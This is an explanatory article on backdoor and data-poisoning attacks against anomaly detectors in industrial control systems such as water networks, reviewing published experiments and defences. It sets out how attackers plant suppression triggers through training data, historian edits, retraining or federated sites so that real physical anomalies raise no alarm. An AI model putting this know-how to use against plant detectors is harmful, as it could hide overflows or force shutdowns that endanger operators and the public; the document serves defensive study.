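# Backdoor attacks on anomaly detectors in industrial control systems: false alarms, missed anomalies and physical risk

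## How anomaly detectors watch an industrial process and what a backdoor changes

An anomaly detector in an industrial control system is a model that learns how a physical process normally behaves and raises an alarm when readings deviate from that behaviour. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model during training and that appears only when the model receives a chosen input pattern, called the trigger. If a waterworks uses a backdoored detector, a tank could overflow without an alarm, or operators could stop a healthy pump because of a false alarm.

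An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that run a physical process such as water treatment or power generation. These systems have long had alarms with fixed limits, such as a maximum tank level. A fixed limit misses a tank level that is within the normal range but implausible because the inlet pump has been off for an hour. Learned detectors are meant to catch such inconsistencies by modelling how readings move together. *Deep-Learning Approach to the Detection and Localization of Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2018) applied this approach to water distribution, using a model that reproduces the patterns of all the hydraulic processes in a network. Vendors now sell products based on the same principle, but *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023)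 points out that little is known about what those products guarantee under attack.

### The path of one reading

In a water storage tank, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves and breakers. The PLC compares the level with a set point and starts or stops a pump. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes this arrangement as a control loop; such loops run continuously, with cycles of milliseconds to minutes.

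A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the value from the PLC at set intervals, perhaps every five seconds or every minute. It shows the value on the operator's screen and stores it in the historian, a database of past process readings. The detector also takes its live data from SCADA, and it sends its alarms to the operators.

The detector depends on stored plant readings when engineers train it and on live readings when it runs. It works from a copy of the data, so someone who alters that copy between SCADA and the detector changes what the detector receives, while the PLC still acts on the original value.

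Most detectors only advise. The US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies sort the uses of AI by plant level in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). At the supervisory level, models analyse SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators, who decide what to do. Models that work on historian data predict when equipment will need maintenance. But some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models themselves, for local anomaly detection and for keeping equipment in a known safe state, and there an output can affect the process before anyone has read it. NIST likewise notes that a control centre may generate actions based on detected events. CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. (Safety instrumented systems, which bring a process to a safe state with their own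 sensors, logic and valves, are often independent of all this.)

If a detector is only advisory, a false alarm does harm only if somebody acts on it. If the detector triggers a shutdown directly, an attacker can use a backdoor to shut down the process just by setting off a false alarm.

### From readings to an alarm

A detector could learn from labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks, but plants have few recorded attacks. Many detectors therefore train only on data that engineers believe shows normal operation. Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this semi-supervised detection, though "normal-only detection" is a plainer name. The weakness of a normal-only detector is that it treats everything in its training data as normal, even if some of it was not.

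The type of detector that matters most for backdoor research is the autoencoder, a neural network with as many outputs as inputs and narrower layers in between. Training adjusts the network so that its outputs match its inputs as closely as possible. The narrow middle layers cannot carry every reading separately, so the network has to rely on regularities in the data. For example, when a certain pump runs, a certain flow rises and the tank sits a little over half full. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an autoencoder, tested at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, that compresses its input to four numbers.

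After training, the network receives live readings and produces its reconstruction of them. If the readings fit the learned regularities, the reconstruction comes out close. If they do not, the network pulls the odd value back towards what usually accompanies the others. The gap is the residual. For a single reading *x* with reconstruction *x̂*, the residual is

*r* = |*x* − *x̂*|

and the detector treats the reading as anomalous when *r* exceeds a threshold *θ*.

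Real detectors watch many readings at once and usually combine their errors into one number, often the mean squared error, which is the average of (*x* − *x̂*)² over all readings. Averaging shrinks the error from a fault that affects only a few readings. If one reading out of 43 is off by 0.35 on a 0-to-1 scale and the network reconstructs the rest perfectly, the mean squared error is only about 0.003, so thresholds on averaged errors have to be small. Blakely and colleagues avoided this by using the largest error across sensors as the score for each moment.

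Engineers then have to choose the threshold, and their methods differ. Blakely and colleagues set their autoencoder's detection threshold at the 85th percentile of the errors on training data, so about 15 percent of the training samples would exceed it. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, instead picked the threshold that performed best on a separate set of data with labelled attacks. That works in research, but a plant that has never recorded an attack has no such data.

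To avoid false alarms from single noisy readings, a detector can require several readings in a row above the threshold. If each normal reading had a 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold and the readings were independent, the chance of three in a row exceeding it would be one in a million. Real readings are not independent, because a sticking sensor is wrong for minutes at a time, but the rule still removes many false alarms. It also delays true alarms by a few readings. *Enhanced Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Water Distribution Systems* uses a related method, smoothing the autoencoder's anomaly scores.

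Three measures describe how well all this works. Recall is the share of truly anomalous samples that the detector flags:

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed anomalies)

A missed anomaly is an anomalous sample that raises no alarm, so the miss rate is one minus recall. The false alarm rate is the share of normal samples that the detector flags. At one reading a minute, even a 1 percent rate produces about 14 false alarms a day.

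Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. The uncompromised autoencoder that Walita and colleagues used as their baseline classified 93.6 percent of test samples correctly, but its recall was 0.597, meaning it missed about four in ten anomalous samples. Its accuracy was still high because most of the samples were normal.

### What a backdoor changes

Walita and colleagues explain backdoors with the example of a face-recognition lock. An attacker adds training pictures of various people in the same red glasses, all labelled as someone with access. The trained system still recognises faces correctly, but it also opens the door to anyone in red glasses. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) expresses this as *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y*(target), where *f* is the model, *x* is the input, *δ* is the trigger the attacker adds, and *y*(target)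 is the answer the attacker wanted.

A backdoor in an autoencoder changes the reconstruction, and therefore the residual, because there is no "normal" or "attack" label for the attacker to swap. In a made-up example, the tank level runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full) and the threshold is 0.10. Given the state of the pumps and flows, the trained network predicts a level of about 0.55.

An attacker now overfills the tank to 0.90. A clean detector still reconstructs 0.55, so the residual is 0.35 and the alarm sounds. A suppression backdoor makes the detector treat a real anomaly as normal. When its trigger is present, the network reconstructs the level as 0.84, the residual shrinks to 0.06, and no alarm sounds. A false-alarm backdoor does the reverse. When the tank is at a normal 0.55, the trigger makes the network reconstruct 0.80, and the residual of 0.25 raises an alarm.

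| Detector and situation | Actual level | Reconstruction | Residual | Alarm at threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean detector, overfilled tank | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Suppression backdoor with trigger, overfilled tank | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 | No |
| False-alarm backdoor with trigger, ordinary level | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 | Yes |

The suppression backdoor only needs to reconstruct the level to within 0.10. The attacker leaves the threshold alone and changes the network's learned weights, so an engineer who checks the detector's settings finds them correct. Nobody can identify the change by reading the weights.

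If an alarm requires three consecutive readings above the threshold, a false-alarm backdoor has to work three times in a row. A suppression backdoor can sometimes fail and still prevent the alarm, as long as it pulls at least one of every three consecutive readings below the threshold.

### Backdoors, poisoning and evasion

Poisoning means corrupting training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor planted through that data is a special case of poisoning because it uses a trigger, which ordinary poisoning does not. Evasion alters only the model's inputs at run time. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how falsified data can hide an ongoing attack from a detector or create false alarms. A backdoor can have the same outcomes, but the attacker works under different constraints.

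| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | At run time only | A method for computing convincing false readings while the attack is under way |
| Ordinary poisoning to hide an attack | During training, then again to carry out that same attack | A close prediction of the sensor values the attack will cause |
| Backdoor | During training, then at run time to present the trigger | Access to the training data or the training process, and a way to present the trigger |

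Walita and colleagues base their case for the backdoor on the last column. To hide a particular attack by ordinary poisoning, the attacker must know beforehand which readings it will produce. Testing the attack on the real plant would set off the detector, and simulating it takes a precise model of the process, which is hard to build from outside. A backdoor avoids this problem because its trigger is meant to conceal any later anomaly, including one the attacker has not yet thought of. The attacker also doesn't need to do the real-time computation that evasion requires.

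This advantage is limited. In the scenario of Walita and colleagues, the attacker must still alter part of the data sent from SCADA to the detector during the attack. An attacker who could alter all of it might replay an old recording of normal operation and would not need a backdoor. They excluded such replay attacks because these require continuously manipulating every sensor and actuator value. The backdoor therefore suits an intruder who has early access to the detector's training but limited access afterwards.

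Ordinary poisoning can also make a detector worse overall. Ozbek and colleagues mixed random attack samples into supposedly normal training data, in an amount equal to 1 percent of that data. The F1 score of their best detector (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are true) fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Testing the detector on trustworthy data reveals a drop that large. A backdoor's author tries to keep performance nearly unchanged when the trigger is absent, so the same test may reveal little.

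### How well uncompromised detectors work

A backdoor can only remove protection that the detector already provided, so the natural baseline is the performance of detectors without a backdoor. Much of the evidence comes from two research datasets.

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) contains recordings from a water treatment testbed in normal operation and under attack. After Ozbek and colleagues cleaned it, it held 449,919 samples of 44 readings each, and about 12 percent of the samples came from attacks. BATADAL (Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms) represents a medium-sized water distribution network modelled on a real one, with 429 pipes, seven storage tanks and 11 pumps. The version Walita and colleagues used has 43 sensor and actuator readings per row, 48,107 rows of normal training data and two test sets with seven attacks each. In some of those attacks, manipulated tank levels and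 pump thresholds make tanks overflow or run dry.

Ozbek and colleagues compared 11 detectors on SWaT, all trained only on clean data from normal operation. An autoencoder that reads sequences of 30 samples had the best F1 score, 0.88, and the lowest score was 0.73. Miss rates ranged from about 14 to 42 percent. These results probably overstate how well the detectors work, because all 11 had their thresholds tuned on labelled attacks, and for ten of them a random split could put neighbouring moments of the same recording into both the training and the test data.

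Results from outside the water sector look weaker. Blakely and colleagues used 30 days of data from 214 sensors and set points at Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, which circulates molten sodium to imitate parts of an advanced reactor but has no nuclear core. They altered copies of the recorded data instead of attacking a live sodium facility. They tested four kinds of detector on 15 attack scenarios, each at five levels of severity, for a total of 300 experiments.

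They measured success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of attack samples flagged against the share of normal samples flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack sample gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

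Change-point detection, which looks statistically for abrupt shifts in the data, did best with a mean AUC of 0.785. A neural network that models each sensor's sequence over time reached 0.636, and a method that detects broken relations between sensors reached 0.621. The autoencoder came last at 0.580, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

These averages call for caution. They include attacks that no operator would expect a detector to catch, such as temperature spikes of a tenth of a degree Celsius or less. These small attacks cannot fully explain the averages, because severity made little difference to detection in most scenarios, and in two of them the stronger attacks were harder to detect. The size of the study is also uncertain. *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the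 same four averages but counts 243 experiments over 12 scenarios.

Blakely and colleagues suggest that an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85 is good enough for automated response. That seems optimistic, because AUC doesn't account for how rare attacks are. Suppose one sample in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector flags 80 percent of the anomalous samples and 1 percent of the normal ones. It would produce more than a hundred false flags for each true one. CISA's advice to keep a human in the loop fits these numbers better.

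A high miss rate makes a suppression backdoor less useful to an attacker, since some attacks would go unnoticed anyway. It also makes tampering harder for the plant to recognize. When a clean detector already misses between one in seven and four in ten anomalous samples, an investigator can learn almost nothing from a single missed attack about whether someone tampered with the model.

### Known incidents

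No confirmed case of a backdoored anomaly detector in a working plant appears to be publicly known. All measurements of such backdoors so far come from research.

Attacks on industrial systems are common. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q1 2026* (2026) counts 131 incidents that victims publicly confirmed in that quarter. The documented methods are more direct than a backdoor. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* describes an attack in which intruders entered through vulnerable internet-facing devices, damaged remote terminal units (field controllers similar to PLCs) and destroyed data on operator screens. Grid operators lost sight and control of the sites, although the affected renewable plants kept producing. Other attackers have targeted controllers rather than the models that monitor them. Infosecurity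 Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports an August 2026 warning from US agencies that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens PLCs.

Few intruders have a reason to spend months tampering with a detector's training data while exposed controllers and screens remain so easy to reach. That is probably the main reason no such attacks are on record, but some may also have gone unnoticed. A working suppression backdoor would look like an ordinary missed anomaly, and an investigator would have to examine the model and its training data to find it.

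## How a backdoor gets into a detector

An attacker gains more from controlling the training process than from controlling the training data, because they can then test the backdoor and adjust it until the detector's ordinary performance looks right. Someone who can only alter the data has to hope that another person's training run produces the intended result. A backdoor can get into a detector by six main routes.

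| Route | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor that trains the model | The vendor's training computers, or an employee there | Full control of the weights, possibly at many customers | The vendor's training logs and data; nothing at the plant |
| Insider at the plant | A legitimate account where engineers prepare data or train models | Control of data, settings and the model file | Account logs, change history, a fingerprint (hash) of the approved model file |
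| Altered historian records | Write access to the historian or to files exported from it | Influence over every model that later trains on those records | Database audit logs, older backups, separate logs kept near the PLC |
| Data gathered for retraining | Control of a sensor or its connection to the PLC | Repeated small changes to what the detector accepts as normal | Manual measurements, calibration records, alarm and retraining logs |
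| Reused pretrained model | The ability to publish or alter a model that the plant adopts | A planted model without entering the plant | Download source, version and file hash, which identify the model but cannot prove it clean |
| Training shared between sites | Control of one participating site | Influence over the detector at every site | Each site's contributions, if the server keeps them |

### Access to the model or the archive

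A plant that buys a trained detector has little chance of finding evidence of a backdoor in its own records, because the attacker inserted the backdoor without touching the plant's historian or computers. The plant can examine the vendor's logs only if the contract allows it. But the attacker also needs access to the plant to present the trigger, unless the trigger occurs naturally. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes artificial triggers, which the attacker adds to the input, from semantic triggers, which are natural features of the input, such as green cars. In a plant, a rare but legitimate operating state could be a semantic trigger.

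An insider may not need to bypass any technical control to plant a backdoor. The engineer who builds a detector trained only on normal data decides which weeks of history count as normal, and can include a week in which an attack took place. An honest engineer can do the same by accident. Ozbek and colleagues list missing labels, misaligned event times and unsafe merging of exports as ways attack readings can end up in an archive of normal operation. Access logs can show who assembled a dataset, but rarely whether that person included the attack readings deliberately.

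An intruder with write access to the historian can change months of past readings in one session. The PLC acted on the true values at the time, so the process shows no trace of the change. To detect it, an investigator would have to compare the historian with a copy that the intruder could not reach.

A plant with little history of its own may take a model trained elsewhere and fine-tune it, meaning continue its training, on local data. This does not reliably remove a backdoor already in the model. Fenaux and colleagues argue, with support from experiments on image recognition, that further training on clean data removes backdoors that changed the model only slightly, but that larger changes are hard to undo without damaging the model's normal performance. Industrial detectors may be harder to attack this way because each plant has its own set of sensors, and the trigger would have to still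 work on them.

### Why detectors need retraining

A detector trained on last year's readings eventually raises alarms about healthy operation, because pumps wear, filters clog, demand changes with the seasons and engineers adjust set points. CISA lists process model drift among the significant risks of using AI in operational technology.

Moriano and colleagues define this concept drift as a change in the joint distribution of readings *X* and labels *Y* (normal or anomalous) from one moment to the next:

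*P*ₜ(*X*, *Y*) ≠ *P*ₜ₊₁(*X*, *Y*)

Drift can be virtual or real. In virtual drift, readings become more or less common but keep their meaning, as when low winter demand leaves a tank fuller than usual. In real drift, the meaning of a reading changes, as when engineers lower the maximum safe level and a tank level of 0.8, once normal, becomes dangerous. A detector trained on normal data alone learns only which readings are usual, so virtual drift is enough to cause false alarms.

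*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work on two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. Drift between the recordings made a detector trained on the older data useless, and retraining on newer data solved the problem.

Retraining gives anyone who controls recent readings some influence over what the detector will accept. That influence is smaller when engineers retrain on more data. One altered hour is about 0.6 percent of a week's data but only about 0.01 percent of a year's. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) points out that standard drift detectors flag a change but do not indicate how much new data reliable retraining requires, so they give engineers little help in choosing how much to use.

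A plant can choose to retrain its detector only on readings that raised no alarm. This blocks sudden, large falsifications, but a patient attacker could send slightly false readings that pass, wait for the detector to learn them, and then send slightly worse ones.

### Poisoning through retraining: the studies of 2020 to 2022

Three linked studies tested this gradual approach on autoencoders. In all three, the attacker controls a sensor, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false value. The attacker knows the detector in full but cannot enter the protected network between the PLC and SCADA. The attacker wants to hide one planned attack, such as reporting a low tank level so that the PLC keeps filling an already full tank. The attacks use no trigger, so they are ordinary poisoning.

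The earliest result favoured the defender. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to hide ten SWaT attacks that involved false sensor values, and could not hide any of them at full size. Most of the false values lay far outside the range of the training data. In one attack, a level sensor read 1.814 on a scale where the highest training value was 1.0.

Kravchik and Shabtai then reduced the attacks and got four of the ten past the detector. In three of these cases, adding two related sensors to the model stopped the poisoning. In the fourth, the reduced attack had never exceeded the threshold of 0.2 in the first place, and a threshold of 0.1 stopped it. They concluded that detectors tied to physical processes are harder to poison than image or malware classifiers.

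In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) hid all seven SWaT attacks they tried from a detector that modelled sequences of two readings. When the detector modelled sequences of 10 to 30 readings, their simpler method still hid six of the seven. It failed to hide an attack in which the reported water level fell slowly, tested at the stricter threshold of 0.1.

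Several things had changed between the two papers:

- **Choice of attacks.** The later paper used only attacks on water-level sensors. It left out three attacks on pressure and flow sensors, which had included the most extreme values in the 2020 set.
- **Size of the false values.** The 2020 paper used the values recorded during the SWaT attacks. The later one simulated the attacks by applying similar changes to normal training data, and no change exceeded the full width of the normalised range.
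- **Retraining.** In 2020 the researchers appended each new batch of poison to the existing training set. In 2021 they continued training the existing model on the new poison and the last part of the original data.

It is hard to tell how much each change contributed. The two results are compatible, however, because the detectors resisted extreme falsifications but not moderate ones.

Both papers used recorded or synthetic data, in which the process cannot respond to a false reading. In a working plant, the PLC acts on the false value, which changes other readings. The 2022 paper therefore added a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which makes two liquid products from four gases. It has 41 measurements and 20 controllers, and it shuts down if pressure, temperature or a liquid level leaves its safe range. The attacker falsified one sensor's readings to force a shutdown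 without early warning.

The reacting process made poisoning much harder. Controllers compensated for small and medium falsifications, while large ones caused an immediate and obvious shutdown. The controllers' responses to the poison also changed other signals abruptly, which triggered the detector's alarms. Each dose of poison also disturbed the plant. In one series of tests, attacks after four doses caused shutdowns more often and at smaller magnitudes than attacks without poisoning, so the attacker risked shutting the plant down too early.

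Kravchik and colleagues overcame these obstacles with two extra models, one to predict how the process would respond and one to predict whether it would shut down. All four attacks they designed succeeded. Poisoning reduced the number of alerts from 276, 73 and 133 to zero for three of the attacks, and from 349 to 71 for the fourth, where the remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to help.

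The successful poisoning attack required extensive experiments on a simulator of the target, which few intruders would have. A more sophisticated poisoning method was too erratic to use on the reacting process. Knowledge of the detector also mattered. In all 70 configurations tested on synthetic data, poison designed for an autoencoder failed to hide the attack from a different type of neural network, although it did reduce the residual.

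Three simple defences made poisoning harder in tests: a lower threshold, longer sequences, and running a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector side by side. Longer sequences reduced the average F1 score on SWaT only slightly, from 0.846 to about 0.82 or 0.83. With both detectors running, the attacker needed 62 poisoning samples for the larger of two synthetic attacks, compared with 8 or 5 against either detector alone.

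The process's reaction protects against poisoning only when the poison enters through a sensor. If an intruder edits the historian, the PLC never receives the false values, so the process doesn't react to them. The process also doesn't react to the trigger in the water-system experiments of Walita and colleagues, where the attacker alters the detector's copy of the data.

### Contaminated archives

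Many plants build or refresh their detectors from archives instead of retraining continuously. Ozbek and colleagues (August 2026) measured what happens when such an archive is not clean. They contaminated the training data of their 11 SWaT detectors in three ways:

- **Random injection** added randomly chosen attack samples and treated them as normal.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** added the attack samples closest to the average normal state.
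- **Feature noise** left the number of samples unchanged but added small random errors to some normal ones.

The contamination budgets were 1, 3, 5 and 10 percent of the clean training data. For most of the detectors, 1 percent is roughly 2,800 samples, or about 46 minutes of recording at SWaT's rate of one reading per second.

The last column below is the clean F1 score minus the largest loss across all 12 combinations of method and budget.

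| Detector | Clean F1 | Clean miss rate | Largest F1 loss | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder (LSTM-AE) | 0.881 | 0.203 | 0.442 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.137 | 0.660 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.874 | 0.201 | 0.674 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.226 | 0.648 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.292 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
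| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.308 | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| Histogram-based score | 0.771 | 0.343 | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.754 | 0.387 | 0.182 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.416 | 0.000 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.726 | 0.321 | 0.126 | 0.60 |

Several of the best detectors on clean data were among the worst on contaminated data. With 1 percent random injection, F1 fell to 0.398 for local outlier factor, 0.335 for nearest neighbours and 0.305 for angle-based detection. These detectors compare a reading with nearby training samples, so if the training data contains a few samples from an attack, later readings from the same attack have close neighbours and look normal. Each of the three detectors missed more than about 70 percent of the attack samples in at least one setting.

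Principal component analysis changed little, because it summarises the main directions in which all the readings vary, and a small share of foreign samples hardly affects those directions. The plain autoencoder was in between and deteriorated gradually, reaching its lowest score at 10 percent random injection.

Similarity-targeted injection often did less damage than random injection at low budgets, but at a 10 percent budget it caused severe losses in some distance- and density-based detectors. Feature noise had little effect on any detector. However, Ozbek and colleagues tested only one small noise level and no coordinated or lasting changes to a sensor, so altered historian values could still be harmful.

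On these numbers, a plant that cannot be sure its archived data is clean would be better off with principal component analysis than with the sequence autoencoder, even though the autoencoder performs better on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues also favour principal component analysis and the support vector machine as compromises. But the evidence comes from one dataset, and they did not tune all the detectors equally.

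The test conditions were also more favourable than those at a real plant would be. After each contaminated training run, Ozbek and colleagues reset the threshold using clean, labelled data, and they also measured performance on clean data. At a real plant, calibration data would often come from the same corrupted archive as the training data. Attack samples treated as normal during calibration would tend to raise the threshold, and if the test data contained the same errors, the engineers might not notice the drop in detection performance.

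None of these experiments used a trigger. They measured general damage to a detector, so a detector that performed well in them could still learn a backdoor from carefully designed samples.

### Training shared between sites

In federated learning, several sites train one model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to the sites, each site trains it on local data, and the server combines the changes they send back. The usual rule is to average them:

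*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + (1/*s*) Σ *u*ᵢ

*w* stands for the model's weights, *s* for the number of sites taking part in the round and *u*ᵢ for the update from site *i*. The server never receives the training data, so it cannot check whether a site labelled an attack as normal. An attacker who controls one site can try to plant a backdoor that reaches all of them. Expelling that site may not remove the backdoor, since *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack designed to keep it working after the attacker stops taking part.

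Most of the recent evidence concerns models trained on labelled examples to classify network traffic, so it applies only indirectly to detectors trained only on normal process readings. The risk to traffic classifiers is well established. *WeiDetect* (Sameera, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study, using data from 46 devices, in which compromised participants planted backdoors that made malicious traffic pass as benign and evaded advanced defences.

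One proposed defence tests each site's model on a validation dataset held by the server and removes models with unusually poor scores. In tests against altered samples and swapped labels, it improved recall for the targeted class by up to 70 percent and the overall F1 score by 1 to 14 percent. A backdoored model could still score well on this check if the validation data lacked the trigger.

Other defences change how the server combines updates. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) compared several of them on industrial network traffic when 30 percent of participants were malicious.

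| Method of combining updates | Backdoor attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.3% |
| Krum (keeps updates close to their neighbours) | 45.2% |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values for each weight) | 38.7% |
| RFA (uses a robust form of average) | 22.4% |
| FLTrust (compares updates with one from trusted data) | 15.3% |
| FLAME (filters updates, limits their size and adds noise) | 12.8% |
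| ZTA-FL (the paper's own method) | 8.7% |

A suppression backdoor that works 8.7 percent of the time would be of little use for hiding an attack that gives the detector many chances to raise an alarm, unless the successes cluster in one kind of attack. But these figures may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

Fenaux and colleagues designed such adaptive attacks against 13 defences, including Krum and FLAME, and broke them with one to four malicious participants out of 20. By their account, filters catch malicious updates that lie far from the honest ones but let close ones through. Fine-tuning the combined model on clean data removes the effect of the close ones but struggles with larger changes. An attacker facing only one of these defences can therefore adjust the size of the update to get past it.

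The best combinations of filtering and fine-tuning withstood every attack tested, even from an adversary who knew all the honest updates in advance. The server needs a clean dataset for this, around 1 to 4 percent of the total training data. Combining the two methods is probably the most promising current defence, though it still needs testing on plant data.

Differences between industrial sites also make filtering harder. Al-Masri (2026) notes in *FedTether* that plain averaging collapses under large malicious updates, while common robust rules lose accuracy when participants have different data. Al-Masri's alternative gives less weight to updates that deviate from the median. It beat robust baselines by up to 42 percentage points of accuracy, although accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to backdoors.

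In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems in a simulation of ten oilfield sites. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that keeps several updates, systematically excluded honest sites with unusual traffic. A plant excluded this way would receive a detector that had learned little about the plant's normal operation.

The system also addresses privacy, since a site's updates can reveal what kinds of traffic it handles. Each site splits its update between two servers so that neither can read it alone. The servers jointly check the update's size and compare its direction with that of an update computed from clean data. When an adaptive attacker controlled 30 percent of sites, the F1 score fell to 0.046 with plain averaging, while the system with an added limit on update size reached 0.641. Multi-Krum, which requires a server to read every update, scored slightly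 higher, at about 0.69.

Backdoors still passed the filter, and adding noise did not guarantee protection. The privacy measures would also complicate a later investigation. The published record lists which sites' updates the servers accepted in each round, but not their contents. An investigator could examine a suspicious update only if both servers had kept their shares of it and agreed to combine them.

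## Hiding real anomalies: experiments on water systems

A normal-only detector treats all its training data as normal, so an attacker who wants to prevent an alarm only has to get a pattern into the training set. The detector then learns the pattern as part of normal operation.

For an autoencoder, this follows from what training minimises, the average squared reconstruction error over all *N* rows of training data:

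*L* = (1/*N*) Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is one row of readings and *x̂*ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of it. Genuine and planted rows enter the sum in the same way. Planted rows that the network reconstructs badly increase *L*, so training adjusts the weights to reconstruct them better. Later readings that resemble the planted rows have a small residual and raise no alarm.

Ordinary poisoning plants readings that get closer to the attack it is meant to hide. The rows planted for a suppression backdoor need not include any attack readings. They combine the trigger with many kinds of ordinary sensor readings.

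The trigger could be a combination of pump states. In genuine data, a pump's state helps the network predict the flow behind it and the level of the tank it fills, so the network can correct an implausible level towards the expected one. In the planted rows, the same combination of pump states appears with both full and half-empty tanks, and with both strong and weak flows. The combination doesn't help predict these readings, so the network does best on the planted rows by passing the sensor readings through unchanged. When the trigger is present, it may then also pass through the reading from an overfilled tank.

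This account is an inference from how autoencoders train. It implies that the network may still fail to reproduce extreme sensor readings, because the planted rows contain only legitimate ones.

### The first backdoor experiments

In 2023, Walita and colleagues published the first study of backdoors in autoencoders that detect anomalies in industrial control systems. They used the BATADAL data and an existing open-source detector for water networks.

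The experiments first used a trigger made of sensor values, then focused on the on/off states of twelve pumps and valves. Of the 4,096 possible combinations of these states, 4,008 never occurred in the training data. An unused combination makes a good trigger because the detector can distinguish it from normal operation, but a simple rule could recognise it for the same reason.

Walita and colleagues tested five variants of the attack and altered 2, 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training data (roughly 960 to 9,600 rows). They measured recall on 1,000 attack samples that carried the trigger, where lower recall means the trigger hid more of them.

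| Variant | Best single recall with trigger | Range over ten training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean detector, no trigger | 0.999 | – |
| Trigger in sensor values | 0.718 | 0.704–0.763 |
| Trigger in pump and valve states, extra rows added | 0.610 | 0.492–0.654 |
| The same, existing rows changed | 0.495 | 0.538–0.615 |
| The same, with a specially selected trigger | 0.303 | 0.443–0.552 |
| Trigger limited to one PLC | 0.721 | 0.646–0.692 |

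The selected trigger worked best. Walita and colleagues found it by using older evasion techniques to search the unused combinations for ones that concealed attacks well. Knowing the detector's internals hardly helped the search. Average recall was 0.38 with triggers found without that knowledge and 0.36 with triggers found using it.

Altering more data did not reliably strengthen the backdoor. When the researchers changed existing rows, recall was 0.747 with 2 percent of the data altered, 0.495 with 10 percent and 0.714 with 20 percent. Chance in the training process also affected the results. The attacker's best result for the selected trigger, a recall of 0.303, was well below the range from ten repeated runs, so an attacker who cannot repeat the training would probably get a weaker backdoor.

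### Which attacks disappeared

Walita and colleagues then tested the detectors on each of the 14 BATADAL attacks. They reported the best values they observed, so a backdoor from a typical training run would probably hide less.

| Attack | Clean detector | Selected trigger | Trigger limited to one PLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| B2 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| B3 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
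| B4 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| B5 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| B6 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| B7 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| B8 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| B9 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| B10 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| B11 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| B12 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| B13 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| B14 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

The selected trigger cut mean recall from 0.58 to 0.19. It hid B10 and B11 completely, but the clean detector had already missed about two-thirds of the samples in those two attacks. About two-thirds of the total drop in recall came from B1, B2, B13 and B14, which the clean detector had caught almost in full.

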